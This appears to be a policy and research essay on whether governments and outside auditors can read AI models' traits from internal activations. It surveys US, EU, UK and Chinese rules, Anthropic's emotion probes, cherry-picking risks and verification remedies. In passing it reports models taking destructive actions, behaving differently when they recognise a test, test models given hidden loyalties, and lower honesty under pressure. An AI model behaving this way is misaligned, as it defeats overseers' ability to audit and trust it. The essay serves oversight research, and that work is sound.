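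The White House has also persuaded companies to hire auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to do so by 31 December 2026, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. The December deadline is part of the same accord that Anthropic signed in September. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor calling the accord nonbinding. The accord doesn't guarantee the auditors any internal access.

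### Buying a politically neutral model

The American government has a rule about the character of models, but it applies only to models the government buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires these language models to be truthful and politically neutral. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers, unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them.

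Russell Vought directs the White House budget office, which tells agencies how to carry out such orders. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, sets out what agencies must ask vendors for:

- an acceptable use policy
- the model, system or data cards, which usually summarize training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report biased answers

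An agency that wants more assurance, for instance about a chatbot the public will use, can also ask for the system prompt, the content filters, and the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. It can ask whether any training took place abroad and whether the vendor changed the model to comply with another country's rules. It can also request the model's scores for honesty and for handling ambiguous questions.

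Vought does not mention activations, and advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose "sensitive technical data, such as specific model weights". This is advice rather than a ban, but a vendor could reasonably argue that raw activations are sensitive too. A request for a trait score is much easier to defend, as a request for a "result" of a bias test. If a vendor measures political lean from activations, an agency could therefore ask for the scores and the method, but it could not check the scores.

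Agencies must treat these requirements as material to payment, so that they can cancel a contract if the vendor won't correct a violation. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) sent instructions to its buyers in May. The guidance does not apply to national security systems. It expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The word "intentionally" makes the rule hard to enforce by measuring a model. A questionnaire or a readout might show that a model leans one way, but not whether someone chose the lean or it came from the training data. Documents about training would be better evidence of intent. Vought asks about training steps that affect factual accuracy, but not about the instructions given to the people who rated the model's answers, where a deliberate lean would probably show.

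Agencies that use an open-weight model under a free licence don't have to apply the contract rules, though Vought tells them to check the model's neutrality first. These are the models whose activations an agency could read without asking anyone.

### State laws and bills in Congress

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), these laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to what extent they involved outside evaluators. A developer can meet these requirements without letting a state official run the model, let alone read its activations. Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance well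 beyond the state.

Several bills in Congress would go further. None is law.

| Bill | Who would test the models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Set binding safety standards and block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Require approval before any release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
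| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 | The Department of Energy | Ban deployment by developers who don't take part |

In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Hashim, Irwin and Ford judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three newer bills. Evaluators under the Act would test models before internal use as well as before release, which would close the gap that the EU's rules probably leave. Unlike METR's team at Anthropic, they would not depend on the company's goodwill. Rep. Celeste Maloy of Utah, the bill's only Republican sponsor, said it "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check developers' work (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

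But working inside a company doesn't guarantee access to activations, as Apollo's and METR's terms at OpenAI show. To guarantee it, a final version of the SAFE AI Act would need to name activations or borrow the EU's wording about inspecting and modifying the system's state. Most of the act's measures would also start only after 18 months, so companies would release and replace several generations of models before the first government evaluator arrived.

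The FRONTIER Act would put private verifiers between the government and the companies. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes the July 2026 version of the bill, which would create a Commerce Department official to license and oversee the verifiers and give that official 180 days to write the licensing rules. The verifiers' access could depend heavily on those rules.

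The oldest of the four bills is the most explicit about access. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) to set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to hand over code, training data, weights and architectural details on request, and face fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part. The department could then take any measurements it liked of a model's activations. A character audit does not need that much access, and copies of the weights at a government department would be an attractive target for thieves.

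Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

### Access by agreement in Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute tests more unreleased models than almost any other public body, but no statute entitles it to them. Companies give it early access voluntarily. In September 2025, Anthropic said the material it had given the institute and CAISI for testing its safeguards included versions of its models without protections, prototypes of new safeguards, and scores from its safety classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content.

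Those scores come from inside Anthropic's systems, but they rate the conversation, not the model's character. As of January 2026, the institute had not piloted white-box access to a closed model. Still, its results on evaluation awareness show how much it can learn without a legal right to access. The arrangement also suits a company that wants advice, because the institute can't impose fines. But the institute has to accept short deadlines, and a company that disliked its questions could stop giving it access.

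### China's question banks

China tests a chatbot's values before releasing it to the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require content to reflect "core socialist values". Any service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

A technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260-003, turned this into a numerical test in February 2024. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subverting state power to discrimination and commercial misconduct. An assessor draws at least 1,000 of them and checks the answers, and at least 90% have to be acceptable. There are separate tests of refusal:

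- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer.
- It must refuse no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer, including questions about China's political system, history and culture.

The second rule stops a developer from passing by making the model silent on politics, because the model has to discuss its country's system acceptably. GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that took effect in November 2025, largely follows the earlier document.

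This is a character audit by questionnaire that scores free-text answers rather than ratings from 1 to 5. The developer can run it or hire someone to. Officials also test models themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that China's internet regulator was putting batches of questions to models from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot.

A sample of 1,000 questions is large enough to estimate a model's rate of acceptable answers precisely. If the true rate is 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or about one percentage point. But the test has the same weakness as other questionnaires, since a developer who writes the questions can train the model on them. A pass shows that the model can give approved answers to familiar kinds of questions, which may be all the regulator wants.

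The Interim Measures also require developers to explain their training data and algorithms during an inspection, and to provide the necessary technical support. An inspector could perhaps use this requirement to ask for activations, but no published case shows one doing so.

### An American test of a Chinese model's politics

Weights that anyone can download let one government test another country's models without permission. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. In September, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. It downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on its own servers, so the company's public service could not influence the results. The DeepSeek models repeated about four times as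 many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models.

CAISI reached this result by scoring the models' answers. Its staff had the weights, so they could also have recorded activations. They could have checked, for instance, whether a model internally represents an answer as false while giving it. This would distinguish a model that has learned to repeat a false claim from one that never learned the claim was false. The written answers matter more to the public, because users read those.

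The result of such a test also depends on what the tester chooses to count. CAISI counted one foreign party's narratives. A Chinese agency could compile a list of American narratives and find that American models repeated more of them. Independent researchers could rerun both tests on open-weight models, since they would need only the questions and the scoring rules.

### Should a state read political or moral traits from inside?

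One argument for allowing it is accountability. Chatbots explain politics to very large numbers of people, and a developer could tilt the explanations without telling anyone. Rep. Sara Jacobs, another sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, makes the general argument: "No industry gets to police itself." The tilt could also appear only under certain conditions. If a developer or an intruder gave a widely used model a secret loyalty like that of AuditBench's pro-Russian test models, a government would have a strong reason to examine more than the model's answers. Developers can already examine a model's internal activations, and it seems odd that a company is allowed to know a model's hidden leanings when an elected government is not.

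The case against government access is that officials could use it to put pressure on speech. If they held a political score for every major model, they could let it be known, without ordering any changes, that models with the wrong score had trouble winning contracts or keeping their export permission. American courts have limited this kind of pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech the officials dislike. The same year, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and extremism. A law demanding political readouts from activations might face a similar challenge, though no court has ruled on one.

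In June 2026, Reps. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed a draft bill that would have ordered a study of how the government encourages or pressures AI companies to moderate content or limit expression, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports.

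There is also a technical problem because a projection has no natural zero. Suppose an official derives a left–right direction from two sets of political texts. The left-wing set projects to 1.0, the right-wing set to 3.0 and a model's average reply to 1.8. The model is (1.8 − 1.0)/(3.0 − 1.0) = 40% of the way across, slightly left of centre. If another official keeps the same direction but chooses milder right-wing texts, which project to 2.4, the model is now (1.8 − 1.0)/(2.4 − 1.0) = 57% of the way across, slightly right of centre. The model has not changed, so whoever picks the reference texts decides what counts as neutral, and a reader who sees only the score can't tell how that choice affected it.

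Paired prompts, which Vought gives as an example of a bias test, avoid this. The auditor asks for the same thing twice with only the party changed, such as a speech praising a Republican senator and one praising a Democrat, and has a judge rate how good each reply is. With *n* pairs and ratings *s*,

D = (1/n) Σ [s(reply about party A) − s(reply about party B)]

A model that treats both sides equally scores zero, and no one has to define the political centre. Equal treatment can still conflict with accuracy when the facts about two politicians differ. But the test needs only an ordinary account, so citizens, journalists and both parties can run it. An auditor with access to the model's activations could use the same pairs to compare its warmth or honesty towards each side. That would be more informative than placing the model on a political scale.

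Developers can also use a direction in a model's activations to change the model. Once a government knows which direction corresponds to criticism of the government, it can ask the developer to steer the model away from that direction or cap activations along it. Lu and colleagues used capping against harmful answers, and it would work the same way on political ones. Officials can already complain about a model's answers to a questionnaire, but a trait direction would also let them tell the developer fairly precisely what to change.

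These arguments are stronger for some traits than for others. If a model asserts a statement that it represents as false, the mismatch is the problem, and the text alone may not reveal it. A hidden loyalty is similar, so governments have a good case for checking activations for dishonesty and concealed aims. Political opinions are different, because a model has to represent many of them to discuss politics, and an internal lean that never affects an answer harms nobody. If the lean does affect answers, auditors can often detect it with paired prompts. Governments have little to gain by reading political opinions from activations, and officials could easily abuse the results.

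The EU's procedure has some of the protections that readings of a model's activations would need. The Commission must give a legal basis and reasons, ask only for access that suits its purpose, and hear the developer before imposing a fine. American export controls gave Anthropic none of these protections. Neither system separates the people who measure a model's character from the people who can punish its developer. Britain's institute comes closer because it has no power to punish anyone, but for the same reason it can't insist on seeing the activations.

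## How far can outsiders trust an internal readout that only the developer has run?

When only the developer can read a closed model's activations, outsiders can judge whether the method is sensible and whether the results fit the model's behaviour. They can't tell how many other readings the developer took, or whether measuring along a different direction would have produced a different result. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026, is a good test case because Anthropic took readings from the model's activations, while two outside parties assessed the model by talking to it.

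### How Anthropic built its emotion probes

The readings appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety. Although emotions are not character traits, Anthropic scores them the same way, by projecting activations onto a direction. It also extracted directions for personality traits and used them to study why the model sometimes took destructive actions.

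The recipe for the emotion directions is public. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, developed it at Anthropic on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had the model write 1,200 one-paragraph stories about a character who feels that emotion, or about 205,000 stories in all. They averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If μ_e is the average for emotion *e*, its direction is

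v_e = μ_e − (1/171) Σ μ_j

where the sum runs over all 171 emotions. The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short fiction.

Some of the resulting directions also responded to things unrelated to emotion. The researchers therefore recorded activations on emotionally neutral text and found the main directions *u₁*, *u₂* and so on that accounted for half of the variation there. They then removed those directions from each emotion direction:

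v_e ← v_e − Σ (v_e · u_i) u_i

If neutral text varied only in the third number of the earlier three-number model, this step would turn (0.8, 0, 0.6) into (0.8, 0, 0). The main findings also held without this step. Sofroniew and colleagues took most of their readings about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers.

Anthropic checked the directions in Sonnet 4.5's activations in several ways. In one test, a user mentions having taken some Tylenol for back pain. The readings changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous, with the rest of the message kept the same. In another, the model chose between pairs of 64 activities, and its choices were used to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Activities that produced a stronger "blissful" reading tended to have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.71. Steering along the "blissful" direction raised an activity's rating by 212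 points on average, and steering along "hostile" lowered it by 303. This is good evidence that the directions influence what the model does, but nobody outside Anthropic could have run the tests.

### What the probes showed in Mythos Preview

Anthropic wrote 450 questions about the model's circumstances, such as how it feels about a conversation ending, and took a reading at the last token before each reply. It subtracted the readings for plain factual questions as a baseline, then compared the results with readings for messages from mildly distressed users.

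Most of the models tested showed similar levels of sadness and joy in the two cases, but Mythos Preview showed clearly less sadness when the question was about itself. The gap was 0.043 on the probe's scale, and rewording 90 of the questions more positively moved the reading by only 0.007. Mythos Preview might also have shown this gap because it reacts more strongly to unhappy users. Anthropic tested this by adding a set of demanding tasks to the comparison and concluded that the difference came mainly from the questions about the model.

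The probe readings matched the model's text only loosely. Anthropic had a judge model score the emotion expressed in each reply, and these scores' correlations with the probe readings ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for valence, which is how positive or negative an emotion is. Squared, these correlations mean that the two measures shared 3% to 21% of their variation. In one reply, the model described something like resistance but "not distress exactly". The judge scored this reply 1.2 out of 10, while the probe readings for depression were two standard deviations above their average.

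Anthropic found that such cases mostly occur when the model describes an emotion without expressing it. A suspicious reader might think the model was hiding distress. Anthropic looked for internal features related to concealment and found some, but thought they could reflect only what the text was about. An outsider would need the activations to test either explanation.

A favourable emotion reading doesn't necessarily indicate good conduct. In earlier versions of Mythos Preview, readings for positive emotions rose before destructive actions, and steering towards those emotions made the actions more likely. Anthropic warns that the probes respond to the emotions of any character in the text, including the user, and reflect the current passage more than any lasting state. A low sadness score is therefore weak evidence of a settled character.

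### What the outside assessors found

Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems might have welfare, did 259 manual interviews with two intermediate versions of the model and ran automated tests of its behaviour. It found that the model was much less suggestible than Claude Opus 4 on questions about AI welfare, was calm about its own nature and tended strongly to hedge.

A clinical psychiatrist spent about 20 hours with an early version of Mythos Preview, in blocks of four to six hours. The psychiatrist found a relatively healthy personality with good impulse control, but also worries about being alone, uncertainty about its identity and a compulsion to earn its worth. The psychiatrist also wrote 400 emotionally charged prompts to provoke psychological defences such as denial, along with 75 control prompts. Another Claude model judged the replies and found a defence in 2% of Mythos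 Preview's, compared with 15% of Opus 4's.

According to all three assessments, the model has a stable way of talking about itself. The psychiatrist also expected the model to carry distress "rooted in fear of failure," which fits some of Anthropic's readings. When a broken tool returned nothing over 847 attempts, the desperation reading rose gradually while the model tried increasingly strange workarounds.

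Anthropic and Eleos disagree more clearly about preferences. Anthropic asked the model to choose between pairs of tasks and concluded that it prefers complex tasks to simple ones. Eleos found that the model says it prefers complex tasks but doesn't choose them over simple ones. More generally, Eleos found that the model's stated preferences among harmless tasks only weakly predicted its choices, whereas Anthropic wrote that the model's self-reports tend to correlate well with its behaviour. Different tasks or model versions could explain the difference. Even so, Anthropic's summary that Eleos "largely corroborates" its findings overstates the agreement.

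Neither outside assessment could corroborate the probes. The card describes interviews and tests of behaviour but mentions no access to activations for either assessor. The assessors also studied earlier versions of the model, while Anthropic tested the final version by default. The card presented Eleos's findings in a summary by Anthropic, which Anthropic had to correct the next day to match the latest version of Eleos's report.

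### Internal readings in later system cards

Anthropic's published emotion readings have varied from model to model. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on emotion-related features during episodes in which the model repeatedly fails to write the word it intends. *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, a review of a later card, has a section on emotion activations. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had no heading for emotion probes in its model welfare chapter. That card covers "character traits" under the automated behavioural audit, in which judge models score transcripts. Its main section on model internals is part of a discussion of how reliable the alignment tests are.

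The November card for Mythos 5.2 follows a similar plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in the card's welfare assessment. The card's best-known finding from internal readings is that awareness of a test shaped the model's behaviour in 43% of audit transcripts. Anthropic therefore seems to use internal readings more to check its own tests than to describe its models' character.

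OpenAI's main published alignment results for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) and Google's for Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) concern the models' behaviour and written reasoning rather than their internal activations.

### What a reader cannot check

A readout depends first on how the developer derived the direction it measures. Sofroniew and colleagues derived theirs from stories that the model wrote, so the "desperate" direction reflects whatever the model associates with the word in fiction. They acknowledge that the directions probably still carry some traces of the stories themselves. The scores might differ if the directions came from real conversations, or if the readout used another layer or an average over the whole reply instead of one token before it.

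The choice of prompts matters just as much. The card gives examples of the 450 questions, but a reader can't run the probes on a new question to see whether the pattern holds.

Thresholds can change what a published figure means. When Anthropic scanned Mythos Preview's training transcripts for signs of deception and similar behaviour, it flagged those with readings in the top 1% relative to a reference set, so the choice of reference set determined which transcripts were flagged. In the Mythos 5.2 audit, a judge gave a transcript 6 or more out of 10 only if the readings linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. A transcript where the model recognized the test but did nothing about it would score 5 at most and not count toward the 43%. cheema complains that confusing wording and incomplete disclosure leave the true prevalence of awareness unclear.

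Readers also can't see the readings that a developer left out. The headings of the September welfare chapter don't mention emotion probes. The results may have been dull, Anthropic may have moved on to better methods, or the results may have looked bad. Nothing suggests that they looked bad, but readers can't rule it out.

The model a developer tests may not be the one people use. Anthropic ran the internal analyses in the alignment chapter of the Mythos Preview card on various early versions of the model, and warns that their behaviour may not fully represent the final version's. Even a readout from the final version applies to the public product only if the company serves the same weights under similar instructions.

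Finally, the developer may have used the readout to guide training. This can make any measure less informative, because the score may improve without the trait improving. Anthropic says it never used internal feature activations as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview. It did sometimes fix training problems that the readings had revealed, which is a sensible use of them. But an outsider can't verify that the readings influenced training only in this indirect way, and other developers may not disclose how they used theirs.

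### Picking the best of twenty

A developer can mislead readers without falsifying anything. Suppose it can build an honesty readout in 20 reasonable ways, by combining five layers with four sets of prompts. Each version gives the model's true score plus a random error. If the errors are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, with density φ and cumulative distribution Φ, the largest of the 20 has an expected value of

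∫ x · 20 φ(x) Φ(x)¹⁹ dx ≈ 1.87

The most favourable version of the readout will look about 1.87 standard deviations better than the truth. If the true score is 60 out of 100 and the standard deviation of the error is 5 points, the developer can expect to publish about 69. The researcher might sincerely believe that the chosen layer gave the clearest signal.

Real versions of a readout wouldn't be independent, because they share a model, a judge and often some of the prompts. If every pair of errors has the correlation *ρ*, each error can be written as

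error_i = √ρ · s + √(1 − ρ) · e_i

where *s* is the same in all 20 versions and *e_i* is particular to one. Choosing the best version can exploit only the second part, so the expected exaggeration shrinks to 1.87 × √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, it is 0.93 standard deviations, and the published score would be about 65 instead of 69.

The shared error *s* still remains, with a standard deviation of about 4.3 points in this example. It might come from a judge model that scores confidence as honesty, which would distort all 20 versions in the same way. Publishing all 20 would remove the exaggeration that comes from picking the best, but wouldn't reveal the shared error.

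### Remedies

The easiest remedy is for the developer to publish its method and the results of every version it tried, including those that found no effect. Anthropic has published much of its method for finding emotion directions, so outsiders can test it on open models. Publishing null results would help more with the problem of developers reporting only their best score, since a reader could average all 20. But readers would have to trust that the list was complete.

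A developer could instead choose the direction, layer, prompts and threshold before testing a new model, and publish a hash, or fingerprint, of those choices. It could later show the originals to an auditor, who would check them against the hash. This is practical for successive versions of one model, which can often share a direction. The developer could still try many directions in private first, or publish 20 hashes and reveal only the choices that gave the most flattering result. It therefore has to publish the hash early, and should publish only one per trait.

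Outsiders could also supply the prompts. Eleos could have written its own 450 questions and asked Anthropic for the readings, which would have shown whether the result depended on Anthropic's wording. This would have been a small addition to the work Eleos was already doing. The developer would still run the calculation, though, and the experiment on falsified responses described earlier suggests that outsiders would catch a substituted answer only some of the time.

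Attested computation addresses that weakness. A secure enclave can show which code processed the prompts, with little extra computation. A cryptographic proof gives stronger assurance. It lets the developer prove that the weights it committed to produced a given reading, without revealing those weights or requiring anyone to trust the hardware.

Proofs take far more computing time. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that proving one run of a model with 13 billion weights took just under 15 minutes. At that rate, the 450 questions would take almost five days. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a model with a trillion weights would need about a year on the same hardware. Newer systems are probably faster, but proving every reading from a frontier model still looks impractical.

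An auditor could reduce the number of proofs needed by checking a random sample. The developer would commit to all 450 readings before the auditor chose 20 for it to prove. If the developer had falsified 10% of the readings, the chance of catching at least one would be about 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A proof or an enclave would show only that the arithmetic was done correctly, not that the direction measures honesty.

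*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary, called an audit card, of who carried out an evaluation, what access they had and who reviewed the results. An audit card stops readers from assuming that an evaluation was more independent than it was, though it can't expose a false reading. A good example of such disclosure is METR's (2026) summary of its tests of Mythos 5.2, which states that the agreement was unpaid, that METR relied on API access and some information from Anthropic, and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. A similar note beside the emotion readings would make clear that only Anthropic had taken them.

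An independent team can derive the direction again with its own examples, judge and layers. This is the most informative remedy and the only one here that directly tests for the shared error. If the same replies rank in the same order on both teams' directions, the score probably doesn't depend on one team's mistakes. The independent team would need averaged activations on its own prompts and some weeks of skilled work. Both teams could still make the same mistake if they used the same judge model or copied the same published method.

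### What METR changed by seeing unpublished evidence

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much an outside reader can add without rerunning all of the developer's measurements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. One is that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations, that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

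METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

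The review kept the main conclusion but changed the reason for believing it. This matters because a conclusion that depends on models' limited abilities will stop holding as models improve. The withheld examples were also less reassuring than the published ones, which shows that selective disclosure can mislead in practice.

A reviewer of a character readout could do similar work by reading the developer's experiment records. The reviewer could count the directions the team tried, find out why it rejected some, and look at the replies where the probe and the judge disagreed most. This would take much less time than deriving everything again, but it works only if the developer kept the failed attempts and shows them all.

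### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for stating how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels cover whole companies, including their security and governance, but they also help classify a single measurement. The last column of the table applies them to a trait readout.

| Level | Typical length and rough cost | Access to models | What an auditor could say about a developer's readout |
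|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | API access to several versions, with raw reasoning and token scores | The description matches the documents, but the auditor largely takes the result on trust |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, with samples of training and testing logs | A sample of the readings can be reproduced, and there is no sign of cherry-picking in that sample |
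| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, with training data and continuous monitoring | Independently derived directions agree, and major undisclosed training is unlikely |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs and inspection of hardware | The result holds even if the developer was trying to deceive the auditor |

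Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain. In January 2026, they thought companies could achieve AAL-1 immediately and AAL-2 by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

On this scale, a readout that no outsider has examined falls below AAL-1. The interviews by Eleos and the psychiatrist don't raise its level, because they tested other claims. METR had roughly AAL-1 access when it tested Mythos 5.2 through the API. METR's team inside Anthropic might reach AAL-2 for a readout if it could rerun some of the measurements.

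At AAL-2, auditors also compare statistical signatures of the audited model and the public one, which would show whether a readout came from the public model. But reproducing a developer's evaluation mostly confirms that the developer followed its own method. If a direction meant to measure honesty actually measures confidence, an auditor who reruns the readout will get the same wrong answer. An audit report should say whether the auditor repeated the developer's readout or built a new one.

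Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A readout should therefore expire when the model gets new weights or a major change to its system prompt.

### The developers' reply

Developers can reply that they know their models best and can notice confounds that an outsider would miss, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with their emotion directions. They can also reply that they already publish more than any rule requires. The Mythos Preview card, for example, is more than 240 pages long, even though Anthropic didn't release the model to the public. No law in force in the EU or the United States appears to require a company to publish emotion or honesty scores from activations. If each published reading brings demands for proofs and audits, a company may decide to publish less.

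The first point is true, but checks are still needed. A company's accountants also know its finances better than any outside auditor, and investors still want an audit because the company gains from a favourable result. In the METR review, the outside reviewer knew the models less well than Anthropic did and still reached a different view of why the risk was low.

The worry about discouraging publication is more serious, because developers disclose voluntarily and can stop at any time. They could give readers some of what they need to judge a readout by stating how many versions of it they tried, which version of the model they tested and whether the readings had influenced training. These statements would reveal almost nothing to competitors.

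Until outsiders check a developer's findings, readers can reasonably give more weight to the ones that embarrass the developer. Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models, and that the company had raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low. It had little to gain from inventing either result. A developer would like to find a low sadness score, so that result needs outside confirmation more.
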